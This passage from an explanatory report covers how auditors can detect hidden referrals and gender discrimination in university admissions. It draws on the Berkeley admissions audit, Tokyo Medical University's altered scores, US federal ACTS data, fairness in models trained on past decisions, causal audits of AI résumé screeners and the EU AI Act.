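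For a yes-or-no referral, the constructive version needs far fewer applications. The researcher attaches a referral to a random half of the applications under each gender. With 500 applications, this measures the value of a referral, averaged over men and women, to within about 8 points either way. Multiplying that error by the roughly 4-point difference in referral rates behind the 1.7-point estimate reduces it to a third of a point. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the professors' referral rates. The same data can also be used to estimate, less precisely, whether the committee gives women's referrals less weight.

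The researcher could also tell some committee members that men get more referrals, to see whether they allow for it. An earlier result suggests they may not. In a 2023 version of their study, Bohren and colleagues told hiring managers that Black applicants' weaker work records reflected discrimination in earlier hiring. The managers still rated them about 0.2 standard deviations lower than white applicants, and nearly all of the gap came from the work records.

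#### Simulating a phone call

A researcher can copy a letter, change the pronouns and show the same text to hundreds of people. A phone call's influence may depend on who is calling, how well the committee member knows them and what favours they owe each other, none of which a researcher can put into a file. There is also no archive of past calls from which to draw realistic examples.

A researcher could replace the referral call with a note on the application saying that a professor has called in support. But committee members who know that a researcher is watching may give the note little weight, particularly if they think that calls shouldn't count. If they add 15 points for the note but would add 40 for a real call, the researcher would attribute 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points of the gap to referrals instead of 0.3 × 40 = 12. Having professors call about fictitious students would be more realistic,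 but the professors would have to deceive their colleagues.

The first stage has the same weakness as the emails to professors, since a profile can't reproduce two years of working in the same laboratory. A professor who treats profiles the same whether they carry a man's or a woman's name may still know many more men than women well enough to recommend them.

A cooperative university could run an experiment with real referrals. It would require professors to direct every call to one official, who would pass on a random half to the committee. Comparing the two halves would show how much a referral affects an applicant's chance of admission. Some applicants would lose an advantage at random, which the university might find hard to justify. Professors who wanted to help a student could also call a committee member directly.

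## Investigations that trace files, and what official data leave out

An experimenter has to imitate a professor's call, but an investigator who can read a university's emails and question its staff may find real calls. Investigators have done this at the University of California and at Tokyo Medical University. Both investigations followed criminal charges over admissions rather than a suspicious pattern in admissions statistics.

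### How names reached Berkeley's admissions office

In March 2019, US prosecutors announced charges against more than 50 people over a scheme that used false information to get students into universities. The University of California had admitted two of those students, and a state legislative committee ordered an audit of the university's campuses in Berkeley, Los Angeles, San Diego and Santa Barbara. The California State Auditor's *The University of California* (2020) identified another 64 applicants whom the campuses had admitted from 2013–14 to 2018–19 because of donations or personal connections.

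Coaches and athletics staff had falsely presented 22 of them as sports recruits. Berkeley admitted the other 42 outside athletics, all in the last three of those years. These 42 applicants had ratings that made admission unlikely. About two thirds had less than a 10% chance, and 13 had the lowest possible ratings.

Berkeley's fundraising office had referred 17 of the 42 because of ties to donors or potential donors. Another 11 had ties to staff or to acquaintances of staff. The remaining 14 came off the waiting list and had connections to donors, staff or other influential people.

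The development office regularly gave the admissions office the names of applicants, and one year it marked some of them as priorities. Berkeley admitted every priority applicant. Staff across the campus also supplied names. In 2014, 2015 and 2016, the director of admissions at the time emailed them offering to look personally at applications from people they knew, one year "in the spirit of professional camaraderie". Admissions staff also kept a "prospect list", mainly for applicants from outreach programmes that help disadvantaged students. They added some applicants because they had connections, and Berkeley admitted several of these while rejecting outreach students with similar or better ratings.

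In one case, a connection seems to have affected a recorded rating as well as the decision. An assistant director met a "VIP student" from a family of potential donors. When the student applied, the director of admissions read the application first and gave it the top rating, while the second reader gave it the lowest. This resembles the version of the invented university in which a referral raises the rating. An auditor who saw only the director's rating would have thought the applicant was strong.

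A referral could also pass through several offices. A member of the university's governing board wrote to Berkeley's chancellor to support an applicant on the waiting list. The chancellor's staff sent the letter to the development office, which forwarded it to admissions. University policy allows board members to send recommendations only through the regular admissions process. Based on the ratings, the applicant had about a 26% chance of admission, and the state auditor concluded that the letter had probably influenced the decision to admit.

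### What the emails proved

The state auditor's staff compared applications and ratings with emails, donation records and team rosters. The emails often showed the motive directly. At Berkeley, coaches repeatedly judged one applicant not good enough to compete, then discussed by email a possible donation from the family. They helped the applicant get in after the family gave the team a large sum. In another case, a former associate dean asked the director of admissions to review an applicant again, and the director replied, "You have to keep it a secret, but good news is coming".

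The count of 64 is a minimum because the state auditor counted only cases with definitive evidence. More than 400 athletes on the teams examined had dropped off their rosters after a year, some of them after doubtful admissions. The development office also seems to have sent a list of names in 2017, but nobody could find it among the emails.

The 42 Berkeley cases all had weak ratings, so the count also leaves out referrals that helped stronger applicants. This omission would be large at the invented university where the committee decides on grades and referrals. Professors there refer 250 applicants with low grades and 250 with high grades, and a referral adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a place in either group. Referrals therefore account for 200 places, but an investigator who looked only at applicants with low grades would find at most half of them.

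The Berkeley cases were too few to show up in a comparison of admission rates. They averaged 14 a year, and Berkeley received 87,000 freshman applications for 2019–20 and admitted 16% of them. If half the applicants were men and all 14 places had gone to men, the men's admission rate would have risen by about 0.03 percentage points, well below the standard error of the gap between men's and women's rates, which would be about 0.25 points.

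An auditor could instead look for applicants whose admission was surprising given their ratings. But Berkeley had no written criteria for choosing among rated applicants. For 2019–20, its College of Letters and Science admitted roughly 1,600 applicants rated "Recommend" or lower and rejected about 600 with higher ratings. A search limited to the lowest ratings would mostly turn up athletes, since two thirds of the admitted athletes who went through Berkeley's ordinary review had the lowest rating. Excluding athletes might leave a list short enough to check against emails.

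The case shows how referrals can reach the people who decide, but it is not evidence of gender discrimination. The California State Auditor describes the 64 applicants as mostly white, with at least half from families earning $150,000 or more a year. It gives no breakdown by gender and avoids gendered pronouns to protect their identities, so the case doesn't show whether men benefit from referrals more than women. In a separate summary, the auditor does warn that readers could see applicants' gender, so implicit bias might affect their ratings.

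To estimate an effect of gender, an auditor would need the gender of every referred applicant, including those the university rejected. The same emails may contain some of their names, because Berkeley admitted only some of the applicants whom staff had asked the director to look at again.

### Why the university's own audit missed the development office

The university had already completed an internal audit of its admissions in February 2020, following the 2019 scandal. The audit found weaknesses in athletic recruitment and in the admission of applicants who did not meet the minimum requirements. It did not detect the influence of Berkeley's development office.

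The university's central office had relied heavily on the campuses to review themselves, and it had not tried to identify improper admissions. An audit of that kind can establish whether a procedure exists, but Berkeley already had conflict-of-interest forms and multiple reviewers, and the three routes ran alongside them. Managers in the admissions office had also taken part in admitting the 42 applicants, so a review based on the office's own account would have relied on people with a reason to leave things out.

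The university's president, Michael Drake, replied that many of the state auditor's recommendations resembled those from the internal audit. The California State Auditor answered that the internal audit had left out significant parts of the admissions process and that the central office had not checked how campuses carried out the internal audit's recommendations. The Los Angeles campus, for example, had declined to ban its development and admissions offices from discussing prospective students.

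The state auditor recommended such a ban for every campus, along with written criteria for choosing among applicants. The auditor also recommended that campuses check donations to athletics made before or after an athlete's admission, and find out why recruits left their teams within a year. Checking only earlier donations would miss the several thousand dollars that one Berkeley family gave after the university had admitted their child.

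### Altered scores in Tokyo

At Tokyo Medical University, officials changed the exam scores themselves. In July 2018, prosecutors indicted a former senior official of Japan's education ministry on charges of helping the university obtain a government subsidy of 35 million yen in exchange for a place for his son. The university asked lawyers to investigate, and DW's *School scandal highlights Japan's sexism problem* (2018) reports that they found officials had subtracted points from every female applicant's score. A manual set out the method, which was meant to keep women to around 30% of the students. Senior officials believed that women were more likely to quit medicine after marrying and having children, leaving the university's hospitals short of staff.

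Officials had also raised the scores of some male applicants they classed as "priority", hoping the applicants' parents would donate. The investigators traced the first cases of manipulation to 2006.

In a causal graph, the deduction is an arrow directly from gender to the recorded score. The bonus is closer to a hidden referral, since it depended on someone wanting a particular applicant admitted. DW describes the favoured applicants as male but doesn't say how many women, if any, had similar backing. The evidence that gender affected admission is therefore much stronger for the deduction.

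#### Why the altered scores would have looked fair

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take a medical school's entrance exam and do equally well. Officials take 10 points off every woman's score, and the school admits everyone with a recorded score of at least 70:

| Original score | Men's recorded score | Men admitted | Women's recorded score | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 80 or more | 200 of 200 | 70 or more | 200 of 200 |
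| 70 to 79 | 70 to 79 | 200 of 200 | 60 to 69 | 0 of 200 |
| Below 70 | Below 70 | 0 of 600 | Below 60 | 0 of 600 |
| All applicants | | 400 of 1,000 | | 200 of 1,000 |

An auditor who has only the recorded scores will find a conditional gap of zero, because everyone with 70 or more gets in and nobody else does. Changing the gender entry doesn't change any admission decision either. The overall rates of 40% and 20% fail the four-fifths rule, but the school could reply that women did worse in the exam, and its file would support that.

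Comparing the applicants' results with their scores in an exam marked elsewhere might have exposed the deduction. If women matched men in the other exam but scored 10 points lower in this one, the school would have to explain the difference. This check would not identify who had changed the scores or rule out a real difference between the two exams.

A panel in the Tokyo case later restored the original scores to count the applicants whom the university had wrongly rejected. This count depends on the number of places. In the example, the deduction pushed 200 women below 70, but 800 people originally scored at least 70 and the school has only 600 places. If the school had filled them in order of original score, it would have admitted 300 women instead of 200. It therefore wrongly rejected 100 women and gave their places to 100 men.

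#### Other Japanese medical schools

The education ministry then examined 80 medical schools. In an interim report that October, it described very likely improper practices at several of them without naming the schools, according to Times Higher Education's *More Japanese universities face admissions discrimination claims* (2018). Some gave certain applicants extra points from the start or gave alumni's children special treatment. Others included apparently irrelevant details such as gender and age in documents explaining decisions that were supposed to depend on exam scores. At some schools, presidents or deans had excluded the staff who ran the exams from the final decisions, so an investigator who questioned only those staff might have learned little.

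A ministry survey in September 2018 found that men were 18% more likely than women to get into medical school. Women's admission rate was therefore about 85% of men's, which passes the four-fifths rule. But a national average can hide large differences between schools, and the rule is so lenient that a moderate deduction applied to every woman would pass it.

Times Higher Education also mentions a more innocent explanation for the shortage of women at Japanese universities, that young women avoid institutions they see as male. This could explain why few women apply, but not why those who apply to medical school get in less often, unless their preparation also differs.

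### What the American government asks colleges to report

The most ambitious attempt to monitor US admissions through official statistics is the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), which the Department of Education added to its regular surveys of colleges in December 2025. President Trump had called for it that August to check whether colleges were complying with a 2023 Supreme Court ruling against the use of race in admissions. NACAC's *ACTS One Pager* (2026) calls it the largest expansion in the history of the federal data system.

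The instructions in the National Center for Education Statistics' *Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS) Package* (2025) tell colleges to prepare a row of data for each student. A government program then turns the rows into tables by race and sex, and colleges submit only the tables. The fields for applicants are:

| Information | Undergraduate applicants | Graduate applicants |
|---|---|---|
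| Race or ethnicity, sex, family income | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the college admitted them | Yes | Yes |
| Admission test scores | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier grades | School average | No |
| Readers' or committee's ratings | No | No |
| Letters of recommendation or referrals | No | No |
| Ties to donors, alumni or staff | No | No |

An older federal survey covers recommendations and alumni ties. IHEP's *What We Can—and Can't—Learn About College Enrollment Trends from Federal Admissions Data* (2026) notes that even when a college is known to consider alumni ties, the survey doesn't show how the college uses them in decisions. IHEP expects the same limitation in ACTS and argues that federal data can show what is happening in admissions but not why.

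At the invented university where the committee bases its decisions on grades and referrals, tables like these would show the 12-point gap but not its cause. The lack of ratings sometimes helps, because an auditor using ACTS has to compare applicants by grades, and this can reveal a gap that would be hidden if the auditor compared them by a rating that referrals had raised.

The ACTS tables cannot be used to compare men's and women's graduate admissions within departments, a comparison that was central to the dispute over Berkeley's 1973 figures. They group graduate programmes into ten broad fields, one of which combines science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

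Gender data may also be incomplete. The Association for Institutional Research, which represents the staff who compile such figures, reports that colleges have been allowed to leave the sex field blank since 17 February 2026. If blanks are more common among rejected applicants than admitted ones, they could distort a comparison of admission rates.

#### Missing records and a court order

*Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome* (Alonso, 2026) describes a survey of 596 institutions by the Association for Institutional Research and the Urban Institute, a think tank. The first round of ACTS asked for seven academic years of data. Only 17% of the institutions had all the undergraduate admissions data, and 15% had all the graduate data. About two thirds needed at least the 200 hours the department had predicted, and 87% said ambiguous definitions made the work harder.

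Some institutions had not kept data on applicants who never enrolled, because of their own or their state's rules on how long to keep records. This is a serious loss for an audit, which needs to compare admitted and rejected applicants.

Seventeen states sued in March 2026. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Saylor (2026), a federal judge in Massachusetts, blocked the department from enforcing the survey against those states' public universities. Saylor found that the government probably had the authority to collect the data, including data by gender, and to use them to look for discrimination, but that the process was flawed. The president had set a 120-day deadline, and the department had skipped its usual expert review and given cursory answers to colleges' objections.

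Three weeks later, Saylor's *Memorandum and Order on Motion of Intervenors for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2026) extended the protection to about 178 more institutions, including Harvard, Yale and Stanford. The survey still applies to colleges outside the case. Both orders are preliminary, so neither settles whether the survey is lawful. IHEP concluded in May that any data released in 2026 were unlikely to be nationally representative. In August, IHEP's *How the Education Department can Strengthen IPEDS Data Quality* (2026) reported that the government had recently convened an expert panel on improving the quality of its college data.

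The Justice Department also sued Harvard for admissions records that it said it needed to check whether the university had stopped using affirmative action. Quinn (2026), in *DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed*, reports that a federal judge dismissed the case on 2 November 2026 but allowed the government to file it again. An outside auditor without the powers of a state or federal agency would probably find it even harder to get a university's files, especially its emails.

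### Logging every referral

Neither the admissions file nor the federal tables contain referrals, so the obvious remedy is to record them. The California State Auditor recommended that the university immediately require everyone involved in admissions decisions to report all attempts to influence them, regardless of source, to a supervisor or the director of undergraduate admissions. A university could go further and enter each referral in the applicant's file, with the date and the names of the referrer and recipient.

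At the invented university, a complete log would show that professors refer 40% of the men and 10% of the women, and that men and women with the same grades and referral status have the same chance of admission. An auditor could then attribute the 12-point gap to referrals with a standard error of less than 2 points, compared with 4.7 points using an email log and a visitor book.

The dates would show which ratings a committee member gave after hearing from a professor. An auditor could then compare those ratings with ones from a colleague who had not heard about the call. Once referred students had graduated, the university could check whether they did better than others with similar grades, and so how much weight a referral deserves. The log would also need to include requests that professors turned down, so that an auditor could tell whether women ask less often or professors refuse them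 more often.

Even with a complete log, an auditor could not separate the benefit of a referral from the benefit of unrecorded research talent, or tell who never had the chance to meet a professor.

#### Ways around the log

Professors could fail to log some calls. Suppose they log every referral of a woman but only half the referrals of men. The log would then list 200 men and 100 women. An auditor who trusted it would attribute 0.1 × 40 = 4 points of the gap to referrals and blame the committee for the other 8. Among applicants with no logged referral, the university would admit 35% of the men and 25% of the women, which looks like direct discrimination. A partial log could lead to a false accusation against the committee while the unlogged calls continued.

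The California cases suggest subtler methods. Staff could log a referral under an acceptable reason. Coaches did this when they described donors' children as athletes, and admissions staff did it when they used a list for disadvantaged students. Staff could also pass a name through the development office, so that the log showed that office rather than the board member who had written the letter. Or a senior official could personally read an application and rate it highly without anyone making a call.

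The log would also be safer with an office outside admissions. At Berkeley, the director of admissions had invited staff to send in names, so a rule requiring staff to report influence to their supervisor or the director would have sent some reports to the person who had asked for the names.

That office could estimate how many referrals the log misses by comparing it with a separate search of emails. Suppose the log holds 300 referrals, the search finds 200, and 120 appear in both. The log then includes 60% of the referrals found in emails, so the estimated total is 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500. Doing this separately for men and women would show whether staff log one group's referrals less often. But the calculation assumes that a referral missing from the log is as likely as any other to appear in an email, and people who hide a referral from the log will probably also avoid writing about it. If that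 raised the overlap from 120 to 180, the estimate would fall to about 333, even though the true number was still 500.

A ban on referrals makes people less likely to log them honestly, because referrers would be admitting to misconduct with each entry. The state auditor recommended both a ban on considering applicants' ties to staff and a duty to report attempts at influence. The two are compatible if the person who receives a referral has to report it, since receiving one breaks no rule. This works less well when the recipient wants to do the referrer a favour.

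Professors' recommendations may contain useful information about a student, so it seems more promising to allow them through a standard form and punish only unlogged ones. Professors would then have less reason to hide a referral. But the university already had an approved channel for board members' letters, and the letter to Berkeley's chancellor bypassed it.

Adding referrals to ACTS would be even harder. Colleges would need a common definition that distinguished a recommendation from a casual remark, and most already found the survey's definitions ambiguous. A college that logged calls carefully would also report more referrals than one that didn't, and could look worse in the published tables because it kept better records.

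## Models trained on records with the referral missing

Referrals can keep affecting admissions after the calls have stopped if a university trains software on its past decisions. Suppose the invented university uses its old admissions file, which omits the referrals, to train a statistical model that predicts whether the committee would admit an applicant. The committee based its decisions on grades and referrals. Among applicants with low grades, it admitted 26% of men and 14% of women. Among those with high grades, it admitted 56% of men and 44% of women.

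### What the model learns from each set of inputs

Developers usually train such a model to minimise either squared error or cross-entropy, both of which measure how far its predicted probabilities are from the outcomes. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) explains that in both cases the best model predicts the average outcome among people with the same inputs.

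If grades are the only input, the model averages over men and women, with and without referrals. It predicts a 20% chance of admission for everyone with low grades and 50% for everyone with high grades. If the university relied on these predictions and took no more calls, men and women with equal grades would have equal chances.

If gender is also an input, the best predictions are the four admission rates in the file, so the model learns the 12-point gap, using gender as a proxy for the missing referral. But the advantage then goes to men, whether or not they were referred, instead of to referred applicants. Under the committee, a man with low grades and no referral had a 10% chance of admission, and a referred woman with low grades had a 50% chance. The model predicts 26% for him and 14% for her.

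Deleting the gender column may not remove the gap between men's and women's predictions. Suppose half of the men list a men's sports team on their applications, and professors refer team members as often as other men. The model still predicts 26% and 56% for team members at the two grades. It predicts 18% and 48% for everyone else, a group that is two thirds women. At either grade, men's predictions are on average 4 points higher than women's. If the remaining features together identified gender perfectly, the gap would return to the full 12 points.

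In the version of the university where a referral raises the committee's rating, the model can also use that rating. It learns the committee's admission rates of 70% for strong ratings and 10% for ordinary ones. Since 56% of men and 44% of women have strong ratings, the model reproduces the 7.2-point gap in past admissions. New referrals will also affect its predictions as long as committee members take calls before rating applicants.

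| Model's inputs | Men's average prediction | Women's average prediction | Effect of changing the gender entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 35% | 35% | None |
| Grades and gender | 41% | 29% | 12 points |
| Grades and team membership | 37% | 33% | None |
| Rating raised by referrals, with or without gender | 43.6% | 36.4% | None |

#### From predictions to places

The gap can widen when the university turns predictions into decisions. Suppose it has 700 places, as many as the committee filled, and gives them to the applicants with the highest predictions. The model that uses gender ranks all 500 men with high grades first and women with high grades next, so these women get the remaining 200 places. The university then admits 50% of men and 20% of women, whereas the committee admitted 41% and 29%.

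Ashurst and colleagues give a more extreme example. Among applicants for a job, 80% of men have a degree in mathematics and 20% in statistics, and for women the shares are reversed. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so men's pass rate is only 1.2 points higher than women's. Software that must predict either a pass or a fail is most accurate if it predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which produces a 60-point gap between men's and women's predicted pass rates.

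Leaving gender out of a model can create a gap that the past decisions did not have. In the version where 90% of women have high grades, the committee admitted 41% of each gender. A model that uses only grades would predict average admission rates of 46% for women and 36% for men. Adding gender would make the averages equal again by giving each woman a predicted chance of admission 12 percentage points lower than that of a man with the same grades. An auditor who compared only overall rates would prefer the model that includes gender, despite this penalty for women.

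### What changing the gender entry leaves out

Three of the four models in the table, including the one that uses the tainted rating, pass the test of changing the gender entry. That test holds the rating fixed, but a woman's rating might have been different if she had been a man. Assume that every woman who got a referral would also have got one as a man, and that a referral never lowers a rating. Then, if the women had been men, 12% of them would have had a strong rating instead of an ordinary one, and a predicted chance of 70% instead of 10%.

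The test also doesn't show why the model gives weight to a feature. The model that uses team membership adds 8 points for it, although the committee was never interested in sport. Those points come from the referrals behind past decisions, and changing the gender entry doesn't remove them.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) sets a stricter standard, under which a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. In this comparison, everything that gender influences, including the rating, may change too. To apply the standard, an auditor needs to know the mediators. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) defends this requirement as common and often realistic, because the mediators are usually in the data. Here the data include the rating but not a referral that acts directly on the decision.

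### Accuracy against past decisions

Developers often choose between models by testing them on past decisions kept out of the training data. A model scores higher on this test if it copies whatever influenced those decisions. To fill the 700 places, the model that uses only grades has to choose at random among the 1,000 applicants with high grades, and about 350 of those it chooses will be people the committee admitted. The model that uses gender picks 500 men, of whom the committee admitted 280, and 200 women, of whom it admitted 88. Its decisions therefore match the committee's for 66.8% of all applicants, compared with 65% for the other model.

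The model that uses gender is more accurate by this standard, although it admits men at two and a half times the rate of women. Its advantage would disappear if the developer could compare both models with the decisions the committee would have made without referrals. The committee would then have admitted 40% of applicants with high grades, regardless of gender, and each model would pick about 280 of them.

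Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, tested how much biased past decisions distort measures of fairness. They used employers' responses to about 40,000 fictitious résumés from an earlier study of age discrimination. Employers called back 19% of younger applicants and 14% of middle-aged and older ones, although the résumés were otherwise comparable. The researchers trained models to predict the callbacks, then compared how often the models picked younger and older applicants who, according to the data, should not have been called back.

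One common remedy is to delete rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. Tested against the employers' actual decisions, a model trained this way seemed to favour older applicants by 3.1 points. Sariola and colleagues then corrected the decisions used for testing. They estimated how much age had affected each one, took callbacks from some younger applicants and gave callbacks to some older ones until the rates matched. Against the corrected decisions, the same model favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points, and a neural network favoured them by 9.5. Correcting the training data as well reduced the first model's gap to 1.7 points but made the model slightly less accurate.

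The reversal shows that the choice of test data can change an audit's conclusion, but the size of the reversal depends on which decisions Sariola and colleagues changed. They say their algorithm is meant to correct the decisions that age influenced most, but as printed it gives callbacks to the older applicants for whom age seems to have mattered least. They also acknowledge that they have no true measure of applicants' quality.

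The correction relies on comparable fictitious applicants, who should have equal callback rates. The invented committee already treats fictitious men and women alike, so a model trained on its responses to them would learn no gender gap, and there would be nothing to correct. The decisions about real applicants do include the effect of referrals, but real men and women may differ in other ways, so nobody knows what their admission rates should have been.

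### Fair rankings when the mediator is hidden

A university could instead correct applicants' scores. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) describes a method that estimates the values people would have in a world where gender had no effect on the outcome by any path. For example, a woman who scores higher than 70% of comparable women gets the score of a man who scores higher than 70% of comparable men. The method adjusts the mediators this way and then the outcome, so it needs data on the mediators.

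In *Rank-Preserving Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Mediators*, Boustani and Bothmann (2026) argue that mediators such as opportunity, preparation and skill are usually hidden. They show that a method can close the gap between groups and still rank individuals unfairly if it corrects the outcome but bypasses the mediator.

Suppose the committee at the invented university gives every applicant 10 points, plus 30 for high grades and 40 for a referral. Men average 41 points and women 29. An analyst who doesn't know about the referrals adds 12 points to every woman's score, which makes men's and women's averages equal overall and at each grade. But if professors had referred women as often as men, 300 of the 1,000 women would have gained 40 points each and the rest nothing.

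| Woman applicant | Original score | Score after adding 12 points | Score if professors referred women as often as men |
|---|---|---|---|
| High grades, would have had a referral as a man | 40 | 52 | 80 |
| High grades, would have had no referral either way | 40 | 52 | 40 |
| Low grades, has a referral | 50 | 62 | 50 |
| High grades, has a referral | 80 | 92 | 80 |

The correction places the woman in the first row 10 points below the woman in the third row, when she should be 30 points above. Matching women's ranks to men's would not solve this. Of the 450 women with high grades and no referral, 150 should move up to 80 points, but all 450 have the same score, so nothing shows which 150 should move.

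#### Inferring the mediator from proxies

Boustani and Bothmann designed their model, Causal Mediator Flows, to extract this information from proxies, or traces, of the hidden mediator. It resembles an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few underlying values, which here represent the mediator. The model also uses normalizing flows, which are reversible transformations between a complicated distribution and a simple one. With these, it follows the causal graph arrow by arrow to estimate how removing the unfair influence would change each person's mediator and, in turn, their outcome.

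At the invented university, the hidden mediator might be how well professors know a student. Suppose professors refer the 40% of men and the 10% of women they know best. If visits and emails accurately showed how well professors knew each woman, the women to move up would be those outside the top 10% of women but within the top 40%.

According to Boustani and Bothmann's abstract, preliminary simulations and a study of law-school rankings suggest that modelling the hidden mediator brings the estimated ranking closer to the fair one and gives useful warnings of uncertainty. The abstract gives no figures. The simulations are the better test of accuracy because the researchers know what each simulated person's score should be, whereas nobody can observe the score a real law student would have had without discrimination. The method also depends on its proxies, and an email log that misses more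 of men's referrals than women's could distort its results, just as it distorts an estimate of the average effect.

### Causal audits of AI résumé screeners

An institution can also have a general-purpose AI model score applications without training it on past decisions. In *PopResume*, a causal audit of such screening, Yu and colleagues used constructed résumés to test four models that read text and four that read images. The résumés were for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers, and each model scored an applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. They analysed gender and race separately, which gave 120 cases across the models, occupations and résumé formats.

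The audit divides the effect of gender or race into three parts. One passes through education and experience, which may be legitimate grounds for a decision. Another passes through names and home states, which act as proxies. The rest is the direct effect. Three of the results for gender, in points on the 100-point scale, show how these parts can offset one another (positive numbers favour men):

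| Model and occupation | Total effect | Direct | Through name and state | Through education and experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, accountants | 2.3 | 3.4 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (text), accountants | 1.1 | 5.3 | −6.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B, construction labourers | 0.2 | −2.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

The last total is indistinguishable from zero. Yu and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in 6 of the 120 cases. They also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé had no photograph and stated neither gender nor race. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

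The direct effects are puzzling, because a model that reads only a résumé can learn an applicant's gender only from what is on it. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models infer gender from details such as names and then use it. But under their definitions, an influence that passes through a name belongs to the proxy path. The direct effects may arise partly because the analysis sorts first names into broad groups, such as male-typical and female-typical, and so misses finer differences between names. The two paths are also hard to separate because few men have female-typical names. The totals therefore seem more reliable than the division between direct and proxy effects. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested the method on models with a known bias. The models they audited date from 2023 to 2025, so current screeners may behave differently.

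The audit can detect only paths through the résumé's contents. It would miss the effect of a phone call that led a manager to move an applicant up the list. It might also count an earlier referral as a qualification. If a friend's recommendation got a man his first job, his résumé would show more years of experience, and the audit would assign any benefit to the path through education and experience.

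### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classifies systems that decide on admission to education as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of automated systems that evaluate applications, transcripts and test scores. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, covers the data used to train and test a system. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data measure, look for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps against those biases. They must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and say how to address them. The data must be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

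The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This helps little with a gender audit, because EU data protection law doesn't classify a person's sex as sensitive data.

Article 10 doesn't explicitly require a university to record referrals, but the duty to identify gaps in the data could still cover a referral that the developer knows about. A developer who learned that professors' calls had influenced past decisions could hardly keep assuming that those decisions measured merit. A developer who didn't know about the calls might meet the duty to look for bias and still miss them, for example if referrals had raised the ratings and left no difference in admissions between men and women with the same rating.
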